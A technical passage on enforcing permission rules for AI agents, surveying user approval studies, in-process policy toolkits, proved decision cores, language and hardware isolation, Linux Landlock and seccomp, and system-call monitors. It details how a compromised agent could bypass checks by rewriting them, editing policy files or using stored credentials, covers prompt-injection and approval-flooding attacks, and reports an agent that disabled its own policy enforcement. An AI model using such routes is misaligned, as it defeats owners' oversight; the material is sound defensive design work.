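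People who write their own rules do not necessarily write strict ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what its user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another group of 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions.

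When asked, the rule-writers approved 66.8 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group that decided on everything. The rules may not have caused this difference, because they determined which questions people saw, and some of the rule-writers joined later without random assignment. The few "never" rules blocked 31 excessive actions without needing a later decision. It therefore seems sensible for developers to supply rules such as R1 by default and let owners loosen them deliberately, rather than rely on owners to write them.

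Strict defaults have a drawback too, because people who find them tiresome may turn them off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule to let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses these prompts.

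### Approval fatigue

People who must answer many approval requests gradually stop paying attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, but this is weak evidence that they have stopped paying attention, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one permission question with a clearly dangerous command during a coding session in a test environment. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more questions.

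Fatigue explains only part of this result, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so owners guarding their own money might do better. Anthropic also used the result to promote Auto Mode, its alternative to asking users for permission. But its figures suggest that people scrutinise some requests more than others. Users rejected 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests, though they may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

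Approval questions don't always show users what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the question showed a command, such as one that runs a setup script, but not its effect on the user's files.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to ask better questions. In one of its examples, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent fills a file with raw invoice rows and later asks to send it to the auditor. The file's name does not reveal the problem, as with the secret contract copied over report.txt, so the core must also tell the owner where the contents came from.

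Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, using one of four displays:

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
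| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when the display gave them more relevant facts, though the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of all the requests they saw were unsafe. An owner who sees one unsafe request in a thousand would probably be less alert.

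Careful answers also take time. At 33 seconds each, 100 questions a day would take 55 minutes. An attacker can exploit this by sending so many requests that the owner approves one to make them stop. ASU allows only one open question per session and locks out an agent after three refusals, but flooding still succeeded in 45 to 60 per cent of trials with simulated approvers.

R2's limit should therefore be high enough that the owner is rarely asked to approve a payment, which means accepting some risk on smaller payments. R1 avoids the problem because the core never asks the owner about deletions outside the project folder. An owner who wants to delete a photograph can do it without the assistant.

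## Enforcement in the same process as the agent

The assistant's core is easiest to put in the same process as the agent. One program calls the model, checks its requests and carries them out, and R1 is an ordinary function that runs before each deletion. Whether a compromised agent can bypass R1 depends mainly on whether the agent supplies code to that process as well as data.

### Data and code

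Suppose the model runs on a company's servers and returns text, which the assistant parses into a tool call to delete an old draft. The text has no effect until the assistant's code acts on it. The model can name any file, but it can't make that code skip the check. R1 therefore holds if the parser has no exploitable flaw, every deletion goes through the check, and the check is correct. A core in a separate process must meet the same conditions.

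Now suppose the owner wants the agent to add up invoices, so the developers give it a tool that runs short Python programs inside the assistant's process. The agent's code has all the process's privileges and shares its memory. It could delete a photograph with Python's ordinary file functions, without triggering the check. It could also change the stored location of the project folder, or replace the checking function with one that approves everything. To keep R1, the developers would have to protect the check's memory and keep the agent's code away from the file functions. Inside one process, the language or the processor has to provide that separation. Python does not, because it lets running code inspect and replace most of a program's functions and data.

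Developers can cross from the first case to the second without noticing. A plug-in that the agent writes and the assistant loads is code. A formula or template is also code if the program that evaluates it can call Python's functions. Opening a file in some formats, including Python's "pickle" format, can run code. Someone therefore has to check every tool for arguments that the process could end up executing.

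### How the Agent Governance Toolkit intercepts a tool call

The Agent Governance Toolkit is a free set of software packages for applying rules to agents. Microsoft (2026) announced it in April and described its policy engine as "the kernel for AI agents". The toolkit works with agent frameworks, which are libraries that repeatedly call a model, read its tool calls and run the tools. Most frameworks let a developer insert functions, called middleware or hooks, that run at set points in this loop.

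*Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) gives the example of a loan assistant with tools to check a credit score, look up rates and approve a small loan. When creating the agent, the developer passes the toolkit's middleware to the framework, along with a list that permits only the first two tools. If the model tries to call the loan approval tool, the middleware blocks the call before the tool runs. The middleware runs in the agent's own process, which Siddique presents as an advantage because it needs no proxy or additional container.

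Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract* (2025) sets out the procedure. An adapter converts the framework's tool call into a standard record of the tool's name, its arguments and the agent's identity. The default interceptor then refuses the call if any of these conditions applies, in this order:

1. The policy requires human approval.
2. The policy lists permitted tools, and this tool is not among them.
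3. The text of the arguments matches a blocked pattern.
4. The agent has used up its permitted number of calls.

None of these checks is enough to enforce R1. The same tool deletes drafts and photographs, so a list of permitted tools can't distinguish between them, and pattern matching checks only the text of a path, not the file it leads to. But developers can add their own interceptors, including one that finds the file's actual location. Such an interceptor can enforce R1 if the agent can send only tool calls and the framework runs the interceptor before every deletion.

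Enforcement cannot reliably prevent bypass once the agent's code runs in the same process. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* forbids any path by which a tool call could bypass interception, but this constrains only programmers who follow the specification. The adapter contract also requires each adapter to have a method that removes the toolkit's wrapper and returns the original agent. This is a reasonable convenience for developers, but in Python any code in the process can call the method. The contract also has each session work from its own copy of the policy. This protects the session from careless later edits to the original, but hostile code could edit the copy.

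### The toolkit's stated limits

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware, not isolation by the operating system's kernel or the hardware. Microsoft's *Architecture* identifies the enforcement boundary as the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* warns that if the adapter and the agent share a process, a compromised agent could alter the information the engine uses to make decisions. For high-security uses, the document recommends evaluating the policy in another process or signing parts of that information. Signing helps only if the agent's code can't reach the signing key.

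The architecture page also recommends running each agent and its middleware together in a container, a group of processes that the operating system confines to certain files and network connections. This could work well for R1, because hostile code in the container can't delete photographs kept outside it, but the container would be enforcing R1, not the middleware. The container helps much less with R2. It needs a connection to the bank, so code inside it could send a large payment without going through the middleware that checks the 500-dollar limit.

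Another option, described in *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), is to place the policy engine in a second container beside the agent's, where the agent's code cannot rewrite the rules. But something in the agent's container must still send each request to the engine and obey the answer. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, which describes the toolkit's newer policy core, divides the work in the same way. The core returns a verdict, and the program that called it has to enforce it. Moving the engine protects the policy from tampering, but to prevent bypass as well, the developers must also move the credentials and permissions needed to act, such as the bank password or the permission to delete files, out of the agent's container.

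Some of the toolkit's limits matter even if the agent contributes only data. If no policy is loaded, the engine allows everything, although the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* also notes that a tool registered under an unexpected name can escape a rule written for its usual name. For both problems, Microsoft recommends strict mode, which refuses anything the policy does not explicitly allow.

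The rules for errors are less clear. The policy engine's specification requires it to fail closed, including when it cannot communicate with an outside policy service. But another part of the specification requires the engine to skip a service that reports an error and to apply the default action if every service reports one. If R1 existed only in such a service and the default was "allow", a failure there could let the agent delete a photograph.

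Another weakness of sharing a process is that the toolkit does not track or withdraw the keys and tokens an agent accumulates during a session. An agent given access to the owner's email for one task may still have that access if planted text takes control of it during the next.

### Why the toolkit's rings are not processor rings

Many processors have privilege levels called rings. The operating system's kernel runs in ring 0 and ordinary programs in ring 3, and the hardware stops a program in ring 3 from reading the kernel's memory. The toolkit borrows the name for a system of trust levels. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026) assigns each agent a score between 0 and 1 and uses it to choose a ring:

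| Ring | Score required | Actions | Default access to files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not available through a score | Administration | Full |
| 1 | Above 0.95, plus consensus | Irreversible changes | Full |
| 2 | Above 0.60 | Reversible changes | Granted folders |
| 3 | None | Reading and research | None |

Permanently deleting a draft is irreversible, so it requires ring 1. But ring 1 has full access to files by default, so the rings would not stop an agent trusted to delete a draft from also deleting a photograph. Microsoft's *ADR 0002* (2026), which records the decision to use rings, accepts that they are coarse and leaves detailed authorisation to other policies.

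The larger difference is that a processor checks every memory access, including those of a program that never requests permission, while the toolkit checks only the requests that reach it. In the toolkit, a ring is a number that the software compares with the number an action requires. mosiddi likens a refusal to a processor blocking an ordinary program that tries to reach kernel memory, but code in the same process as the toolkit can open a file directly or change the ring number.

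A high score is also weak evidence that an agent will handle its next request safely. An agent may behave well for months and then read an invoice with planted instructions, and its score will not fall until the toolkit detects something wrong. Even then, the reference implementation can record that the agent is in quarantine but does not enforce the quarantine. The kill switch depends on a function that the developer must supply, and the agent keeps running if that function is missing or takes too long.

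### Agenra and its proofs

Even a check that nobody can bypass may contain mistakes. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, try to rule out some of them by writing the decision core in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs about programs. Their main example is an agent that must send the public parts of a private report to Alice, at most once. It works as follows:

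1. The agent reads the report and receives a handle, a reference that stands for the report in later calls.
2. An application function selects the public fields and produces a second handle.
3. A designated directory lookup supplies Alice's address, and the core stores it as the only permitted recipient.
4. The agent asks to send the public fields. Python passes the request to a separate Lean process, which checks the data's classification, the recipient and the number of sends left.
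5. Lean deducts one send, and then Python runs the mail tool. A failed send still counts, so the agent cannot use failures to obtain extra attempts.

The proofs cover the part of this that runs in Lean. They show, for example, that each counter stays within its limit and that the permitted address can come only from the designated lookup. They assume that calls run one at a time and that the application correctly records which data went into which result. They also assume that the Python code translates the policy faithfully and runs exactly the call that Lean approved.

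The interface relies on the identity of objects in Python's memory, which Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge "does not isolate arbitrary Python code". Hostile code in the Python process could not simply overwrite the number of sends left, because Lean keeps that number in its own process. But Python runs the mail tool, so the code could bypass Lean and call the tool directly. The proofs would still be correct, but they would not cover an email sent that way.

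For an agent restricted to tool calls, the proofs can rule out errors that ordinary testing may miss. Suppose the owner gives the agent two single-use permissions, the first to delete draft B and the second to delete draft A. For each deletion, the core uses the first permission that fits. The owner later widens the first permission to cover either draft, which seems harmless. If the agent now deletes A, it uses up the wider permission. The core then refuses the legitimate deletion of B but would allow an unwanted second deletion of A, for instance after the owner restores it.

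Agenra checks such changes by comparing the old and new counters. Whenever the old policy would accept a call, the new one must accept it too, and the two sets of counters must remain in a matching state. If this is true at the start and after every possible step, it is true for sequences of any length. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy changes to test the method. It certified all 21 that preserved the existing tasks and none of the 30 that broke one. The share of real developers' changes that it could certify is unknown. Certification also doesn't mean a change is safe. For example, raising the limit from one email to two preserves every existing task, but it allows a second email to Alice.

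In trials with two language models, planted instructions caused unauthorised sends of the raw report in 15 of 20 unguarded runs with Qwen and 1 of 20 with Hermes. There were none with either Agenra or an ordinary check that the researchers had written by hand, so the proved core showed no advantage over careful conventional code in this test. When the researchers replayed recorded calls, Agenra's original policy accepted five that the handwritten check rejected, because the policy did not require the email's text to come from the function that selects public fields. The core had applied the policy correctly, but the policy was incomplete, and adding the missing rule stopped all five calls.

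### The Java Security Manager

Java's designers tried for decades to let trusted and untrusted code share a process. Java suited this because it does not let ordinary code read or write arbitrary memory addresses. Its first release, in 1996, included the Security Manager, mainly to contain applets, which were small programs that web pages could load into a visitor's browser. Before opening or deleting a file, Java's library called the Security Manager to check whether the operation was allowed.

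Later versions made this decision by examining the call stack, the chain of function calls that led to that point. Normally, every piece of code in the chain needed the permission. If an untrusted plug-in asked a trusted library to delete a photograph, the manager would refuse because the plug-in lacked the permission, even though the library had it. This directly defended against the confused deputy problem. A Java policy could express R1 by granting the plug-in permission to delete only in the project folder.

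The defence depended on a very large library having no serious flaws. In 2012 and 2013, attackers used flaws in that library to let hostile applets switch off the Security Manager. Browsers later dropped support for applets, which removed the main reason for having the Security Manager.

JEP 411, the 2021 proposal that deprecated Java's Security Manager, gives several other reasons. The permission model was brittle because a developer who wanted to restrict one kind of action still had to list every other permission the program needed. An owner who cared only about R1 would have had to do the same. The model was difficult for library authors because any code that called a library tended to need the library's permissions too. The checks could also be slow, and Java had always left the manager off by default for programs started from the command line. Few people used it, yet Java's developers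 had to maintain permission checks throughout the Java class library.

JEP 486 permanently disabled the Security Manager in Java 24, released in 2025. Java's developers recommend containers and other protection outside the Java process for confining untrusted code. Their experience shows how hard language-based protection is to maintain across a large general-purpose library, though it doesn't prove that such protection is impossible. It would be even harder to maintain in Python, because Python gives running code much more access to a program's internals.

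### Python's audit hooks

Python's audit hooks look suitable for enforcing R1. These hooks, proposed in PEP 578 and added in Python 3.8 in 2019, are functions that Python calls when a program does something notable, such as opening a file or importing a library. A hook receives details of the event and can stop the action by raising an error. The assistant could install a hook that examines every deletion made through Python's standard functions, including deletions by libraries written without R1 in mind.

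However, PEP 578 presents the hooks as a way to observe what Python code does, not as a sandbox, and refers to earlier failed attempts to build a sandbox inside Python. Python's documentation says that malicious code can easily disable or bypass hooks installed from Python itself. Installing them from C before Python starts makes this harder, but libraries written in C can still act without triggering an event, and some Python modules can alter memory directly. The hooks are much better at catching a faulty clean-up script, which isn't written to avoid them.

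### Spectre and shared memory

Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, can let code learn the contents of memory it shouldn't reach, even when the language otherwise confines that code correctly. To save time, a processor predicts which way a program will branch and starts work on that path before the condition has been checked. It may predict that a bounds check will succeed and briefly read memory that the check should have put out of reach. When the check fails, the processor discards the result, but the read leaves traces in its cache, a small store of recently used data. Code can sometimes recover the value by measuring how long later reads take.

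In *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), Ross McIlroy and colleagues at Google concluded that a programming language alone cannot stop untrusted code from reading data in the same process. This is one reason Chrome uses Site Isolation.

Spectre lets code read memory but not change it, so the code could not use Spectre to rewrite R1 or move the project folder. But if the process held a key for signing approvals, the code might read it and forge an approval under R2. It might also read the tax return that R3 protects without asking the core to open the file.

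### Software fault isolation and WebAssembly

Some techniques separate modules within one process by changing their code before it runs. One is software fault isolation, which Robert Wahbe and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993). A tool adds instructions before each of a module's writes to memory so that the address always falls in the module's own area.

Suppose, in decimal, that the agent's code owns addresses 7,000,000 to 7,999,999 and R1's settings are at 3,250,000. The added instructions replace the first digit of every address with 7, so an attempt to write to 3,250,000 lands at 7,250,000 and damages only the agent's own data. Real systems do this with binary digits, and they also restrict jumps so that the code cannot skip the added instructions. Wahbe and colleagues found that protecting writes and jumps slowed programs by roughly 4 per cent,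 and that also protecting reads raised this to roughly 20 per cent.

WebAssembly, a program format that browsers and other software can run, uses the same idea. Each module has its own area of memory, and every address is a position within that area. A module has no access to files or the network unless the surrounding program supplies a function for it. WebAssembly can therefore address both of R1's problems, because the agent's code cannot write to the check and its only way to delete a file can be a function that calls the check.

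The agent's Python code would need its own copy of the Python interpreter, compiled to WebAssembly, because code that shares an interpreter with the check would still share its objects. *Not So Fast* (Abhinav Jangda and colleagues, 2019) found that a set of demanding programs ran on average 45 per cent slower as WebAssembly than as ordinary machine code in Firefox, and 55 per cent slower in Chrome. Runtimes have changed since then, and adding up invoices takes little computation. A bigger difficulty may be that some Python libraries do not work in WebAssembly. The runtime also becomes part of the trusted computing base, and Spectre remains a concern unless the runtime has specific defences against it.

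### Memory protection keys

Some processors can divide a process's memory with less overhead. With Intel's memory protection keys, the operating system labels each page, a small block of memory, with one of 16 keys. A processor register controls whether the running code can read or write the pages under each key. The core could keep its policy and counters under one key and turn off access to that key before running the agent's code.

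However, ordinary code can change the register, so hostile code could turn the key back on. *ERIM* (Anjo Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by inspecting a program's machine code and making sure that any instruction able to change the register appears only where it cannot give the untrusted part access. Switching between the two parts is fast because it does not involve the operating system. ERIM added less than 1 per cent to running time at 100,000 switches per second, which is far more switches than an assistant would need.

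Protection keys cover memory but not files, so without further restrictions the agent's code could still ask the operating system to delete a photograph. The operating system can also become a confused deputy. In *PKU Pitfalls* (2020), R. Joseph Connor and colleagues showed that hostile code could defeat ERIM and a similar system by getting the kernel to access memory for it, because the kernel did not always enforce the keys. A developer who uses protection keys therefore also has to filter the requests the agent's code makes to the operating system.

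### CHERI

CHERI, a research project led by the University of Cambridge and SRI International, changes the processor. In most programs a pointer is a number that gives a memory address, so code can make a pointer to anywhere. CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities, which also record the range of memory they cover and what the holder may do with that memory. The hardware keeps a hidden mark on each valid capability and removes the mark if code tries to forge or alter one. Code can make a narrower capability from one it holds, but not a wider one.

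An assistant on such a processor could give the agent's code capabilities for its own data and for a single entry point into the core. The code would have no capability for R1's settings, so it could not read or write them through ordinary memory accesses. Capabilities can also set much finer boundaries than pages can. But they are twice the size of ordinary 64-bit pointers, some software needs changes, and ordinary laptops do not have CHERI processors. As with protection keys, the system has to control what the code can ask the operating system to do.

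### When in-process checks are worthwhile

In-process checks work well against mistakes, such as a model trying to free disk space by deleting the photographs. A simple function can block the call, and because it has the tool's name and arguments, it can also return an explanation so the agent can try something else. If the agent writes code, a Python audit hook can stop a script that names the wrong folder, because the agent didn't write the script to evade the hook.

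In-process checks can also withstand deliberate attack if the agent supplies only data, not code. An assistant with a few fixed tools, no way to run code and a careful parser gets much of the benefit of a separate core and has fewer parts to build. An attacker using prompt injection may control every request the model makes, but that alone does not give them control of the process.

Speed is a weaker reason to share a process. Microsoft reports less than 0.1 milliseconds for a policy decision in the same process. For whole workflows of three to five calls, Shivakumar and colleagues measured medians of 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds with the separate Lean process and 0.8 to 1.5 milliseconds with their Python version. All of these times are short compared with the time a language model usually takes to produce a tool call.

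The main danger is that developers will keep relying on a check designed for mistakes after the agent can run code. The developers who add the invoice tool would therefore have to change more than the list of permitted tools. They could run the agent's Python in WebAssembly with copies of the invoices and no function for deleting files or making payments. The existing check could then keep handling the agent's tool calls in the main process.

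## Enforcement in a separate process with the same privileges

The developers could move the core into its own process instead of confining the agent's code inside the assistant's process. The agent's code could then no longer overwrite the function that checks R1. On most laptops, though, both processes would still run under the owner's account, and operating systems grant most rights to accounts, not to individual programs.

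### What two processes of one account share

Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked and small enough to verify. Separate memory helps prevent tampering, but processes running under the same account share other things that undermine all three requirements.

The family photographs belong to the owner's account, so the agent's code can delete them without sending the core a request. R1's check is therefore not always invoked. The same failure occurs with R2's check if the core keeps the bank's access key in a file that the owner's account can read, because the agent can use the key to make a payment directly.

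Shared settings make the core easier to tamper with. The policy, the core's program and the instructions for starting it are usually files. An agent that can write to any of them can change what the core enforces, though the change may not take effect until the core restarts.

The running core is exposed too. Operating systems let an account stop its own programs, and some let it attach debugging tools that can read and change a program's memory. Changing the core's memory is tampering. Stopping the core breaks constant invocation only if the agent has another way to act. If only the core can make payments, stopping it stops all payments.

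The size requirement fails because any program running under the owner's account could interfere with the core. The trusted computing base therefore grows to include the owner's browser, games and everything else on the account, and nobody can verify all of that code. Android avoids much of this problem by giving each app its own account, but desktop systems generally do not.

In March 2026, Jozu, which sells controls for AI agents, claimed that an agent in its early tests had disabled its own policy enforcement to finish a task, according to Help Net Security's *Jozu Agent Guard targets AI agents that evade controls*.

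A separate process is still useful because the operating system can give the core and the agent different rights only if they run in different processes.

### Separate accounts

Suppose the developers create a new account for the core. The agent can no longer read the core's memory, stop it or rewrite its files. But if the agent stays under the owner's account, it can still delete the photographs, because the owner can. The agent therefore needs an account of its own as well:

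- The owner's account holds the photographs, the tax return and everything else.
- The core's account holds the policy, the log and the bank credentials, and can change files in the project folder.
- The agent's account can open the project folder but none of the owner's other private files.

The operating system now blocks the agent from deleting a photograph, even if the agent never contacts the core. The window also needs limits, since it normally runs on the owner's desktop under the owner's account. The browser component that draws the window may have a sandbox that provides these limits.

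The core's account should not have administrator rights, or a mistake in the core could put the whole laptop at risk. Someone needs those rights once, to create the accounts. Separate accounts can also be a nuisance in daily use, because a chapter that the agent creates belongs to the agent's account, and the owner may be unable to edit it unless the developers set up the project folder carefully.

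### Restrictions that a process cannot lift

Linux also lets a process give up rights permanently. This works without administrator rights, and it can confine an agent that runs under the owner's account. The core can start the agent in five steps:

1. It creates a new process, which closes any open files the agent doesn't need.
2. The new process sets a flag called no_new_privs.
3. It accepts a list of the folders it may use, through a part of Linux called Landlock.
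4. It installs a filter on its system calls, through a mechanism called seccomp.
5. It starts the agent's program, which inherits all of these restrictions.

Once a process has set the no_new_privs flag, starting a program no longer gives it extra privileges. This matters because some programs run with more privileges than the account that starts them. A program for changing passwords, for example, may run with an administrator's rights because it has to edit a protected file, and an agent that found a flaw in it could gain those rights. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, every child process inherits the flag and none can unset it. The flag does not remove privileges the process already has or stop another program from passing the process an open file.

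Seccomp limits which system calls a process can make. Most programs never use many of the calls that Linux offers, and any of those calls could contain a flaw. The filter can read a call's number and direct arguments, but it can't follow pointers. When the agent tries to delete a file, the filter can read the memory address where the path is stored but not the path. This restriction is deliberate, because the agent could change the path after the filter had read it. Seccomp can therefore block every deletion by the agent, but it can't allow the agent to delete drafts while stopping it from deleting photographs. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* says that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox".

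Landlock can distinguish between the two files. The process lists the folders it may use and what it may do in each, such as reading system programs and changing files in the project folder. Outside those folders, Linux refuses the kinds of access that the rules cover. Salaün explains in *Landlock* (2026) that a process can later add restrictions but never remove any. If it adds a second set of rules, both sets and the ordinary account permissions must allow an action.

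Several details of Landlock matter for R1. Landlock treats deleting a file and emptying it as separate rights, so the rules have to withhold both. It also blocks a process from moving a file into a folder where the process would have more rights over it. Otherwise the agent could move a photograph into the project folder and delete it there. A restricted process can't attach debugging tools to a process outside its restrictions, and the developers can also block it from sending stop signals to such a process. These limits protect the running core even if it shares an account with the restricted process.

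Landlock has gaps as well. It does not restrict files that the process opened before the rules took effect, so the first step closes those files. It can't yet prevent changes to a file's permissions or owner. Its network rules can specify only port numbers, and almost all websites use the same port, so an agent that is allowed to contact one website can contact nearly any of them.

Older versions of Linux lack some of these protections. Salaün recommends that a program check which ones are available and use as many as it can, and his sample code carries on without Landlock if the kernel does not support it. That is sensible for a program that restricts itself as a precaution, but an assistant that relies on Landlock to enforce R1 should refuse to start the agent if a protection that R1 needs is missing.

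The macOS equivalent is Seatbelt. A process runs under a profile that lists the files and network connections it may use, and its child processes inherit the profile. Apple has deprecated the command that applies custom profiles, so developers who depend on it could lose it in a future version of macOS.

### Policy files and credentials

Even when the core and the agent have separate accounts, making the policy file read-only for the agent isn't enough to protect it. On Linux and macOS, an agent that can write to the folder containing the file can replace the file with a new one. The policy therefore belongs in a folder that only the core's account can change, inside other folders that the agent can't change either. The core's program and its start-up settings need the same protection.

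Credentials need more care than policy files because an agent can do harm just by reading them. The core should store the bank's access key where only the core's account can open it, and add the key to a payment after checking R2. The agent can then request a payment without seeing the key. Copies of the key are easy to overlook. Developers often put keys in environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to every program it starts. The owner's browser may also hold a login to the bank, which an agent running under the owner's account might be able to use.

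### Why Linux checks access inside the kernel

Landlock is one of several Linux security modules, components that add access rules to the kernel. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes the framework that these modules share. The paper's *LSM Design* section explains why the framework does not use a simpler design that checks each system call as it arrives, which developers could have added without modifying the kernel. A check at that point is open to the check-to-use gap, may repeat work that the kernel does later, and may lack information required for the decision.

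They instead placed the checks, called hooks, deeper in the kernel, just before it accesses the file or other object. By then the kernel has followed every link in the path and found the file. At each hook, the module decides whether a subject S may perform an operation OP on an object OBJ. For R1, S is the agent's process, OP is deletion and OBJ is the photograph, whatever path the agent used to name it. These checks implement Anderson's table of users, operations and objects within the operating system.

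The hooks mostly restrict access. If the kernel has already refused an action, it doesn't call the module, so in most cases a badly written module can't grant access that the ordinary permissions deny. Wright and his colleagues accepted this limit partly because letting modules override both the kernel's refusals and its approvals would have required many more hooks.

The drawback of the design is that the hooks are spread through a very large program. Complete mediation requires the kernel's developers to place a hook on every route to a protected object, including routes they add later. An assistant's developers can't check this themselves and have to trust the kernel's developers.

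### What each repair covers

No single repair protects everything that processes under one account share, so developers need to combine them.

| Repair | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts for the core and the agent | The core's memory, files and log, and the owner's private files | Anything the agent's own account may do, and flaws in programs that run with extra privileges |
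| no_new_privs | Against gaining privileges by starting such programs | Privileges the agent already has, and open files it receives from other programs |
| Seccomp | The kernel, by blocking system calls the agent does not need | Rules about particular files, because the filter cannot read paths |
| Landlock or Seatbelt | Files outside the permitted folders, even under the owner's account | Damage inside those folders and, with Landlock, files opened earlier and the choice of website |
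| Policy files the agent cannot write | The rules themselves | Mistakes in the rules |
| Credentials held only by the core | Against payments that skip R2's check | Harmful payments that R2 permits |

### NVIDIA's guidance

In January 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, published *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. The guidance starts from the problem that coding agents run commands under the user's account, with all the user's permissions. An application can inspect a tool call before it runs, but once the call has started another program, the application can't see or control what that program does. An attacker can therefore use an approved tool to reach a forbidden one. Operating-system controls still apply because they cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

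The team says the operating system must block connections to all but known-good locations, writes outside the project folder, and all changes to the agent's configuration files. It also recommends running the agent and everything it starts under a separate account where possible, and supplying credentials without sharing them with the agent.

The rule about configuration files applies even inside the project folder. These files can contain commands that run automatically, for example each time the user submits a request, and often outside the sandbox. An agent that could edit them might escape every other restriction, so NVIDIA advises that the agent's software should be unable to edit them even with the user's approval. Users have to edit the files themselves, which also prevents them from approving a change without reading it.

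Landlock makes this rule awkward to apply because permission to write in a folder covers everything below it, so developers can't easily exclude one configuration file from a project folder where the agent may write. They can keep the file outside that folder, or have the operating system present it to the agent as read-only.

For other actions, the team proposes four tiers. First, a company lists critical files that the agent can never access, even if someone changes a setting or approves a request. Second, the agent may work freely in the project folder, except on the configuration files. Third, specific exceptions allow what particular tasks need, such as reading one login key. Fourth, everything else requires approval each time, because an approval that also covers later actions is inadequate. In the assistant, R1 belongs in the first tier, since the core refuses any deletion outside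 the project folder and does not ask the owner for approval.

The team bases this advice on its experience attacking such agents and gives no measurements of how much each control helps. Its reasons for the mandatory controls are still convincing, because each of these controls blocks a route that attackers can use without needing another flaw in the system.

### Windows containment

Grida's developers had no operating-system sandbox to use on Windows, so they left its file functions unconfined there. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) announced tools that may fill this gap. A developer writes one policy, and Windows enforces it through whichever type of isolation suits the work.

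Microsoft planned to release two types of isolation as early previews soon after the announcement. Process isolation runs the agent's code in a process that can't reach files or network domains outside the policy. It is fast, and GitHub's command-line coding agent already uses it. Session isolation gives the agent a separate Windows session with its own account. The agent can't access the owner's desktop, clipboard, keyboard or mouse, and Windows records its actions under the agent's name.

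For the assistant, session isolation is the Windows version of separate accounts. It also helps with R2, because an agent in another session can't draw a false approval question on the owner's screen or fake a click on the real one. It doesn't protect against a compromised window, which still runs in the owner's session. The first release supports only sessions without their own desktop, so it doesn't suit an agent that has to operate ordinary programs by clicking.

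Microsoft listed small virtual machines and Linux containers as future additions. Its service for running agents on separate cloud computers was already on sale but did not yet use the same policies. The announcement describes what Microsoft intends but contains no test results to show how well the isolation withstands attack.

### AgentBouncer

All of these controls apply fixed rules. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, November 2026) combines system-call checks with a language model that judges whether an action fits the task. In the paper's example, a coding agent uses a tool described as checking the format of a code change. The tool does check the format, but it also secretly deletes a system file. The tool call and its output look harmless, and the deletion is visible only as a system call.

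AgentBouncer handles that call as follows:

1. The kernel pauses the system call and passes it to AgentBouncer, which runs outside the container where the tools run.
2. AgentBouncer reduces the call to an operation, a resource and, for files, whether the access is a read or a write.
3. It looks for an earlier decision on the same request, and then for a match in a list of 60 standard permissions, such as running system programs.
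4. If neither settles the matter, it checks whether the model has already approved a whole folder that contains the file.
5. Otherwise it asks the model whether the action is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. The less necessary the action seems, the surer the model must be that it is safe.
6. The kernel then carries out the call or returns a permission error.

In the example, the model rejects the deletion, but the tool still finishes its check and the agent completes its task. Network requests go through a proxy, so the model can evaluate each request's web address and contents as well as the destination computer.

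Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of delivering them, such as planted instructions and malicious tools, to make 340 attacks. They ran these against a coding agent that was working on real programming problems:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec, with fixed rules for tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% |
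| AgentSentinel, which stops a process after a harmful event | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |

In 24 attacks, AgentSentinel stopped the process only after the full damage had been done, which shows why the decision has to come before the action. AgentBouncer wrongly refused a system call in 3.4 per cent of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25 per cent of them failed as a result, because most programs can cope with one refusal.

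On tasks without an attack, AgentBouncer increased the average time from 60 to 108 seconds (79 per cent) and the cost of using language models by 38 per cent (less than half a cent per task). An average task needed about 28,000 decisions, of which the model made about eight. Without the list and the stored decisions, the model would have had to make all of them, which would have taken more than 25 hours and cost about 13 dollars per task.

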